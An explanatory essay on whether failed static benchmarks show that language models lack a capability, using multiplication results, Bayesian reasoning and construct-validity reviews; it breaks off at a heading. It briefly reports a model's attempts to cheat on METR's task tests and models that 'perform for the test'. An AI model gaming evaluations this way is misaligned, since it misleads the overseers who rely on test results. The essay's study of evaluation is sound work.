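# Static Benchmarks as Evidence of What Language Models Cannot Do

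## What is a static benchmark, and what does it mean to say a model lacks a capability?

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a set correct answer or passing condition, that testers give unchanged to every AI model they compare. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Researchers and companies read high scores on such tests as signs of progress, and often read low scores as proof that a model lacks some ability. Low scores can be hard to reconcile with what the models do elsewhere. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that language models have produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but remain unreliable at arithmetic.

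### How a model answers and how a tester scores it

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and it then produces an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next token. A token is a chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Models divide text into tokens differently, which matters for arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits, so a 12-digit number becomes four tokens, while models in the Qwen family use one token per digit. The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's first was o1, which Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates to December 2024. Because developers keep updating their models,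 careful testers name the snapshot they used, which is a dated version that doesn't change.

To build a benchmark, someone writes or collects the items, settles the correct answers, fixes the wording of the prompt and writes a program that scores the replies. Florian Brand, a research engineer who builds benchmarks, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that undergraduates wrote the items at first, followed by doctoral students and then leading experts, and that even the experts are sometimes slightly wrong.

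In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), a very small static benchmark, one person asked 67 models to work out seven fixed products five times each, for a score out of 35. The hardest item is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which equals 121,932,631,112,635,269. In May 2025 no model was marked right on it. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35. Between the two runs the tester found that the software had rounded the 18-digit product in the answer key, so a perfect reply in 2025 could have been marked wrong. Nobody reran the older models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on that item came from the models.

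A benchmark score counts the answers that match under a marking rule, so it also depends on that rule. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on addition with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer," using 100 such prompts for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The marking program deleted commas and then took the run of digits closest to the true sum. If the sum was 1234, it accepted "1,234" and "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999", but rejected "1 234" because of the space.

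### Performance and capability

A model's performance is what it did on particular items in a particular set-up. Its capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a given test brings it out. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated a speaker's underlying competence from what the speaker happens to say. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to machines, using the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. She may only have misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) may be unable to reply in the required format and yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. The book concludes that passing one test does not establish a capacity, and "neither does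 failure prove its absence".

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their account. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes, and "tried" excludes replies that never attempted the task, though it is unclear what trying means for a program, hence the quotation marks. Testers cannot directly observe whether a model meets either condition. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that evaluators see only performance on specific tasks, each of which draws on several abilities at once, so they have to infer a capability from many varied results.

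An inability claim is a claim that a model, a kind of model or a system lacks a capability. A false negative occurs when a model fails a test for a capability it has.

A user interacts with a model through a harness, the software that prompts the model, runs any tools, checks answers and retries. Bie and colleagues tested the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in two systems, one where it worked alone and one where it could execute code. Alone, its accuracy at addition dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. With code execution, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its accuracy held up, with occasional errors when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

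### Four claims about one multiplication

Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply two 12-digit numbers and the model gets the answer wrong. People use low scores on tasks like this to support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it says about 12-digit products | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot claim | This snapshot failed these products in this set-up | A marking error |
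| Model claim | This model cannot do them with any prompt, any amount of working or any number of attempts | The same model succeeding in another set-up |
| Kind claim | No model of this kind can | One such model that succeeds |
| System claim | No system built around such a model can | One working system, with tools allowed |

Multiplying two 12-digit numbers by the school method takes 144 single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure difficulty by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two numbers times how many of those digits are non-zero. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. For two 12-digit numbers without zeros, it is 24 × 24 = 576. Across models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family, accuracy was often close to zero once the load passed 100.

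A simple formula explains much of the fall. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *N* steps right is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 144 steps, that is about 23% at a 1% error rate per step and about 87% at 0.1%. A model can therefore go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding by making fewer slips, without gaining a new skill. A tester who sees only the wrong final products cannot tell whether the model lacks the method or has it and slips.

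When asked for the answer with no working, general-purpose models fail at multiplication long before the numbers reach 12 digits. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, asked this way, got 5% of products of two 4-digit numbers right and none with two 5-digit numbers. In 2026 Bolton and colleagues tested small open models on pairs of 3-digit numbers, and Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right and Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. These results support snapshot claims, but even those depend on the set-up. Bolton and colleagues cut off every reply after ten tokens, which is enough for the products they used. A product of two 12-digit numbers has 23 or 24 digits, so under the same limit a model that writes one digit per token would score zero however well it multiplied.

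Written working can weaken the claim that a model lacks a capability. *Large Language Models* (2026) tested one model on three products of a 2-digit and a 3-digit number. When simply asked, the model got one right, and it gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611. When the prompt set out the steps of the method, it got all three right.

Results are less consistent for longer numbers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) showed GPT-4 five worked examples before asking it to multiply pairs of 9-digit numbers, and it scored zero with and without written working. GPT-2 Small, a far smaller and older model, scored 100% on the same task after being trained to write out the steps. Later in 2024, Deng told the University of Waterloo that o1 struggled beyond nine digits, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had struggled with four. The perfect scores of June 2026 included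 a 9-digit pair, which is the closest of these results to the 12-digit case.

The 12-digit example gives a clear answer on **the kind claim**. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each token's representation draws on those of the tokens before it. Shen and colleagues trained a transformer of GPT-2 Small's size from scratch on 300,000 multiplications. They padded every number with zeros to the same length and wrote each product backwards, so the model began with the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The model scored 1.00 on pairs of 12-digit numbers without writing out any intermediate steps. Training with the usual data format had failed at four digits.

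Deng and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They trained GPT-2 Small to write out its working, then gradually removed the working as training continued. The final model multiplied two 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps, compared with zero after ordinary training. *Why Can’t Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares the same two training methods on 4-digit numbers, and again only the gradual method worked.

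So "no transformer can multiply 12-digit numbers at once" is false. A defender can still make the narrower claim that no general-purpose chat model trained in the ordinary way can do it. Shen and colleagues' model was trained only on multiplication, so its success doesn't refute that claim. Much of the argument over inability claims depends on which kind of model a claim covers, and authors often leave this unstated.

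Researchers do generalize from tests of particular models to claims about a whole kind of model. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave seven models sums of many small products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. Every model was perfect up to 12 products, and its accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30, although the largest model was about thirty times the size of the smallest. Patil and colleagues read this as "a hard architectural constraint". Because models of such different sizes collapsed in the same range, the result is evidence that size alone does not help. But the seven models also shared one system prompt and one set of test conditions, and a fault in those would produce the same pattern. Their test on long sums of one repeated number is another reason for caution. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms, but Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed perfect up to 300 because it turned the addition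 into a multiplication.

**With a calculator**, the system claim fails, because a model can solve the problem by copying the two numbers into the calculator and copying back the result. Bie and colleagues' code-execution run shows that such systems work for addition, though imperfectly. A correct answer doesn't establish that a model can multiply without tools, either. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* notes that some commercial models that now multiply well may be using tools behind the scenes. Few people would defend the system claim for multiplication, but it deserves serious consideration for tasks with no ready-made calculator, though it is hard to establish.

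### Who relies on inability claims

Scientists who study how neural networks compute usually want a claim about a kind of model, since a limit of one snapshot has little theoretical interest. A bank choosing software for its accounts cares instead whether the whole product, including any calculator it uses, adds correctly. The model's score without tools can overstate or understate the product's accuracy.

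Safety teams need the strongest claims about what a model cannot do. If a developer wants to release a model on the ground that it cannot help with some dangerous task, showing that it failed a test in one set-up is weak reassurance, because a determined user will try other prompts and add tools. Evaluators are wary of single figures. In June 2026 METR, a research group that tests models before release, estimated the length of task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 if it discarded them and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Regulators depend on numbers that others produce. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s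 Measurement Trap* (2026) criticises them for building AI oversight on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test".

### Hardt's case, and the dispute around it

Experts disagree about how much any of these readers should take from a benchmark. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on the subject in 2026, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can still be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He gives his reasons in an essay, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A benchmark splits the data in two, lets developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranks their models on the test part. Statisticians advise keeping the test part locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet, where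 developers tuned their models against it for years. In theory this should have failed, and Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

He attributes their success to rankings that replicate across datasets. The order of models on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny images, largely matches their order on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, retrained the main models on it and got the same order. Absolute scores do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Benchmarks therefore give weaker support to a claim that a model cannot do something, which depends on its absolute score, than to a claim that one model is better than another.

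Hardt argues that language models have also weakened the rankings. Developers train them on huge scrapes of the web, so testers no longer know which models were trained on similar questions. Many benchmarks now merge dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the list can reorder the leaders. As models overtake the people who grade them, testers are also running out of ways to check the answers. To correct for unequal preparation, he proposes briefly training every model on the same task data before the test. Replacing fixed tests with ones that grow harder as models improve is not a simple solution, because progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds, as Hardt's group reports proving in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

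Hardt's repair makes comparisons fairer by preparing models equally, but that preparation may still not be good enough to show what a model cannot do. The multiplication results are an example. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the task before testing it, and with ordinary training it still scored zero on 9-digit pairs. Only the gradual method showed that the model could learn the task.

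Others doubt that benchmarks measure ability at all. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued that a finite set of items tied to one context cannot represent a general ability such as "language understanding". They question the benchmarks' construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's case for ranking models trained on the same data but rejects reading scores as measurements of language models.

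The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht goes further in argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*. He says a paper concluding that something cannot be predicted is an invalid kind of AI paper, because somebody will soon change the rules slightly and prove it wrong. Bie and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They tried several other prompts for their additions, found none that did significantly better, and argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on wording as long as the intent is clear. That is a fair demand from a buyer who needs every sum to be right, but it is a demand for reliable performance, and a model can have the capability without meeting it. Recht's objection weakens the model claim and the kind claim but not the snapshot claim, because GPT-4's zero on 5-digit pairs in 2023 is still a correct record of what that model did with that prompt.

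## When does a failed test justify the conclusion that a model cannot do the task?

Anyone who concludes from GPT-4's zero on 5-digit pairs that the model cannot multiply such numbers relies on further assumptions. Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. If the model has the capability, the item is sound, the instructions are clear, the output limit is long enough and the model attempts the task, then the model passes.
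2. The model fails.
3. So at least one of the five conditions in step 1 is false.

A failed test shows only that at least one of the five conditions was not met. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, a tester has to rule out failures in the other four, and all four do fail in practice. A rounded answer key made one item in the *LLM Mental Math* test unsound. A ten-token limit is too short for a 12-digit product. A child or a model can misread what a false-belief question asks for. A model that refuses a question about explosives has not attempted it, so its score on that question is a poor guide to what it could have written.

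Step 1 is also too strong, because a capable model sometimes makes mistakes. "Passes" should be "usually passes", which makes the inference probabilistic.

### How much one failure should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Write C for "the model has the capability" and F for "the model failed the test":

P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) / [P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)]

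Here P(C) is the probability the reader gave, before the test, to the model having the capability, and P(F | C) is the probability that a capable model fails the test anyway. Suppose P(C) is 0.5 and a model without the capability always fails. If capable models fail 40% of the time, because of vague instructions or a tight output limit, then after one failure the chance that the model is capable is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If capable models fail only 5% of the time, that chance is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5), or about 5%.

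The starting estimate matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Chance of capability before the test | After one failure, if capable models fail 5% of the time | After one failure, if capable models fail 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 78% |

Two people can read the same wrong answer and reasonably disagree about whether the model can do the task, if one of them has already seen it do similar things. A benchmark score does not settle the disagreement, because it doesn't include the rate at which models that can do the task still fail the test.

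More failures strengthen the conclusion that a model cannot do the task only if they have separate causes. If each failure by a capable model were an independent accident with a 40% chance, the estimated chance that the model can do the task would fall from 29% after one failure to 14% after two and 1% after five. But if the 40% is the chance that the set-up contains a fault that spoils every item, such as an output limit that is too short, the estimate is still 29% after a hundred failures.

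A failure is most informative when the test is much easier than the task in question, since a model that could do the task would rarely fail the test. Safety testers rely on this reasoning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The argument holds only if the model tried to answer the questions, and developers train their models to refuse many such questions.

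### What zero successes in 100 trials establishes

A model with success rate *p* fails 100 independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^100. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a tester who sees no successes in 100 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a general approximation in which the interval after *n* trials without a success runs from 0 to −log(α)/*n* at confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence −log(α) is almost exactly 3, so the approximation is called the "rule of three". The rule is familiar in medicine, where it can bound the risk of a complication that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero observed cases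 do not mean zero risk.

Testers can also calculate how many consecutive failures they need before concluding that a model's success rate is below some threshold ε. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up, which gives 299 failures for a rate below 1% and 598 for a rate below 0.5%. No number of failures shows that the rate is zero. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would score zero on 100 trials about 61% of the time and on 1,000 trials about 0.7% of the time. Whether one success in 200 matters depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful outputs a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

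The bound applies only to the pool the items came from and the set-up used in the test. It also assumes independent trials, and benchmark items are often too similar to be independent. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites evidence that models' results on different prompts from the same benchmark are highly correlated, partly because the prompts are similar in meaning. A hundred near-copies of one question may provide little more information than ten. Asking one question a hundred times gives a bound for that question alone, and if the software always picks the model's most likely token, the hundred trials count as only one.

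We also can't tell from the bound why the rate is low. A model that cannot multiply and a model that multiplies well but has to stop after ten tokens would both score 0 out of 100 on 12-digit products.

### Competence, performance and fair comparison

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because infants and animals can't explain their mistakes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their methods to machines. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers showed infants puppet shows with some objects resting on a surface and others floating, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. They had some grasp of gravity but lacked the motor control to act on it. Other failures persist under a fairer test. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn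 to speak, possibly because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, and adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, a vision network confidently labels images of meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A person would never say that unprompted, but the network can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

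Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They observe that researchers regularly warn against inferring competence from good performance, but almost never against inferring incompetence from bad performance. They call the second mistake "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks factors outside the tested skill that can keep a model from showing it.

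Some of these factors lie in the question. Hu and Frank asked models which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was better, with 1 or 2 as the answer. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. The probabilities often showed a better command of grammar than the answers did. To answer the question, a model must also be able to report a judgement about grammar, a skill that speakers don't need in order to use grammar correctly.

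A model may also fail a test because it was given too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model called Huginn-0125 that can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. Given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big", it preferred "jars" after a few rounds and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more, with the same parameters throughout. Interference between two methods in the same model can cause failure too. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer as it learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It had already formed a general method while its test accuracy was still poor, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered.

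Comparing models with people can mislead when the two are prepared differently. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) reported that people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better, including on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. The original result was accurate as a report of performance, but it did not support the conclusion that people have a grammatical competence the models lack.

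Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". The paper instead proposes treating a model's probabilities over strings of text as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. Katzir's position is hard to reconcile with Huginn-0125, where the same parameters give a wrong answer or a right one depending on how long they run. His position is more reasonable as a warning that, while tiredness, nerves and limited working memory can explain people's errors, anyone defending a model has to show which constraint caused its failure.

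### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin try to specify which failures count by defining a capability as reliable success when the model "tries". They explain the definition through Kevin, an imaginary man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. We learn little about his ability from errors he makes in bad light, or from his successes if he has memorised the label of every vase in the test.

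Some researchers treat a model as only its parameters and architecture. They count the division of text into tokens, the prompt and the method of picking tokens as background conditions, like the lighting in a room. They think most of their colleagues implicitly assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. This definition is too broad, because a model can succeed by coincidence. For example, a model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked for 23 + 34 may reply 57 only because it was told to. So they also require that the best explanation of the output is that the model was directed at the task.

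One way to test whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change its reply, and changing "+" to "plus" should not. Testers generate many questions, run them under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and measure the success rate among the rest for each set. The model has the capability if it is reliable under at least one set of conditions, so testers can conclude that it cannot do the task only if it is reliable under none.

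Counting only the questions a model tries to answer excludes refusals and misread questions, so capable models fail less often and the remaining failures are more informative. The method has weak points, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the half of the test that uses irrelevant changes is unavailable. If a model tries on only a handful of questions, its record on them is weak evidence. And a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech might still satisfy "it would succeed if it tried", although most people would say it had lost the ability.

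### Successes can mislead too

We have assumed so far that an incapable model always fails. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, it passes 25% of the time by guessing, which makes a pass weaker evidence of capability. If capable models pass 60% of the time, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is capable should be 71% confident after one pass. A failure is also slightly weaker evidence of incapability, since it leaves a 35% chance that the model is capable instead of 29%.

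The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine called Blockhead that finds every reply in a stored table. *Language models and the ineffable* applies this thought experiment to language models and concludes that, for any task researchers can set and grade in words, a system could in principle produce all the right outputs by a method other than the one they had in mind. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a model relying on a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, since it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table.

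This argument matters more in practice when the table is small. There are about 8 × 10^23 pairs of 12-digit numbers, far more than any model could store, so memorisation can't explain consistent success on pairs drawn at random. A large model could easily memorise every question in MMLU, however, so the argument is strongest against public benchmarks with fixed items. Harding and Sharadin cite a study showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs.

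Shortcuts are a subtler problem than memorised answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission judged his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face, because he was reading the questioner's expression.

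In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Mitchell's group (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in reasoning models. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells change according to a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. They also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The paper reports that, on the same puzzles, accuracy alone overestimated the models' abilities when the grids were given as text and underestimated them when the grids were given as images. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence of ability, because a solver may apply one rule and describe another.

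### Do failures on altered items show a missing competence?

Fodor argues that high scores are mostly misleading, but that failures on altered or deliberately awkward items, along with studies of models' internal workings, are strong evidence that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. In one study he cites, GPT-4 scored zero on two of five variants of a false-belief task and nearly 100% on slightly different ones. In others, ChatGPT's arithmetic got 70% worse when the problem included irrelevant information, and its answers to factual questions changed between 20% and 40% of the time when researchers reworded the questions.

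These failures are more informative than a low score alone because they also cast doubt on the models' correct answers. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a model whose answer changes when an irrelevant detail changes was probably not doing the intended task when it got the original right. Fodor's evidence supports the claim that the tested versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked reliable command of these tasks. It is weaker support for the claim that they could not do them at all, since GPT-4 nearly always succeeded on some variants.

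It can be hard to tell whether an altered test item is the same task or a harder one. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and told people and models the new order. People did about as well as before but the GPT models did much worse, so Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly without a tool. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. An experiment can settle this by having something else do the counting. Webb and colleagues are right about the cause if the model then recovers, and their explanation fails if it doesn't.

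*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which researchers require near-perfect accuracy before they call a model competent but overlook people's mistakes. Fodor avoids this in one case by citing a study that compared ChatGPT with people. ChatGPT judged ungrammatical sentences correctly roughly 35% of the time, and people 75%. But the study asked for explicit judgements, and Hu and Frank found that these can understate the knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities.

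Looking inside a model could help, and Millière and Rathkopf call it the most direct way to find out whether some outside factor caused a failure. The results can be evidence for or against the model having the ability. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had a general method that its test scores did not reflect. If researchers find a model using a shortcut, they can attribute some of its successes to that shortcut, but if they find no general method, they may have looked in the wrong place. Finding the right information inside a model is not enough to show ability either, because the information may not affect what the model does.

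### Can "it could have done it" ever be wrong?

If a model counts as able to do a task whenever some set of conditions would bring out reliable success, critics can fairly ask what would count against a claimed capability. No finite list of failures refutes the claim, because there is always another prompt to try. One reliable success would refute a claim of inability, though no number of failures would prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and by that standard "the model cannot do this" is a better claim than "the model could do this under the right conditions".

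In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) uses Popper's standard of refutability against claims that language models can reason and make discoveries. He objects that researchers seldom report failed attempts or publish the full exchange between scientist and model, and that nobody can repeat the experiments because companies keep updating the models. It is reasonable to make the same demands of anyone who explains away a model's failure. The claim that a better prompt would have worked is not testable, whereas the claim that the output limit was too short predicts success under a longer limit and is refuted if the model still fails.

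Firestone examined a case in which the usual excuses for a model's failure did not seem to apply. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks, a type of neural network widely used for images, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did not get significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argued that human limitations couldn't be the cause, since people did better. The networks had the same two labels to choose from as people did, and the images did not favour human vision in any obvious way, since ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks. He concluded that the networks probably lacked the competence, though another test might still reveal it.

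Later work overturned Kim and colleagues' broader claim of a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction from input to output, to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that certain transformers, already trained on other images, learned the same-different relation and applied it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. Puebla and Bowers had found in 2022 that convolutional networks did well on images like those in their training and much worse on others. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) later reported success with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones.

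The later papers do not show that Kim and colleagues' nine trained networks could have told same from different. Firestone's checks on the test conditions were good grounds for concluding that those networks could not do the task. The claim that no network of that kind could do it also depended on how anyone might train one, which no check on the test could cover.

An inability claim about a single model is easier to defend if it names the conditions it covers. Harding and Sharadin describe "deployment-specific" abilities, for which testers hold fixed whatever the user can't change. For a chatbot on a website, testers can then vary little besides the prompt. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful reply. The model behind it would keep its general ability to write such replies, but the product would lack the deployment-specific ability.

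## Does a benchmark measure the ability it is named after?

Recording every condition of a failed test does not show which ability the failure concerns. In GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school maths word problems, a model can get a problem wrong because it misunderstands the story, makes an arithmetic error or puts the final number where the marking program does not look for it. A wrong answer is therefore not always a failure of mathematical reasoning, the ability people often cite GSM8K as testing.

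Psychologists have worried about construct validity since the 1950s, because they study things such as intelligence and personality that nobody can measure directly. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists five kinds of evidence for it: whether the items cover the whole ability, whether test takers reach their answers in the way the test assumes, whether the answers form the expected patterns, whether scores correlate with other measures as theory predicts, and what happens when people act on the scores. Researchers need to gather this evidence again for a new kind of test taker. A personality questionnaire that works well for people means little for a model that agrees with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

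### Omitted skills and extra demands

A test can leave out part of the ability it is named after. Lin's example is a study of moral reasoning that uses only trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies, and ignores questions of care or character. Similarly, the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model copes with larger numbers (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring what Matters*). Omissions mostly lead people to overrate a model, because it may do well on the tested part and badly on the rest. They can also lead people to claim too broad an inability, for example by concluding from failed trolley problems that a model cannot reason about morals at all.

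A test can also require skills outside the ability it is named after. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) calls this construct overrepresentation, and it directly causes false negatives. Suppose a model plans the right solution to 95% of word problems, does the arithmetic correctly 85% of the time and follows the required answer format 90% of the time. If these are independent, it scores 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 73%. Someone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning would think the model reasons badly on 27% of the problems, when it does so on only 5%.

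Testers can correct for this by measuring the extra skills separately. Dividing 0.73 by the model's arithmetic and formatting rates (0.85 × 0.90) recovers the 95%. This assumes that errors in the three skills are independent, but long problems probably strain all three at once. Extra demands can also distort comparisons between models. Bean and colleagues warn that complex instructions hurt weaker models most.

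### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers guard against such faults. They gathered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They filled in the same questionnaire for every paper.

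A review of benchmark papers found that 78% define the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 53% offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Around 21% require a structured answer format such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model. 81% mark at least some answers by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected form may be marked wrong. Fewer than one benchmark in ten uses complete real-world tasks.

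These percentages are approximate, because when two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers what designers wrote about their tests, and a test can be sound even if nobody defended it in print. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, a reader who sees a low score on a typical academic benchmark usually can't tell from the paper whether the designers separated the named ability from the other skills the items require.

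The review ends by recommending that benchmark designers define the ability, control for other skills, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for models that have already seen the questions, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. Error analysis matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. Bean and colleagues cite a team that ran the same tasks many times and found that its best scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce, so the model could solve the tasks but seldom did.

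Bean and colleagues also apply the checklist to GSM8K. Its designers knew that arithmetic could obscure reasoning and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest building this into the benchmark by letting every model submit an expression for the marking program to evaluate. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths but are less sure about reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

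### Comparing one test with others

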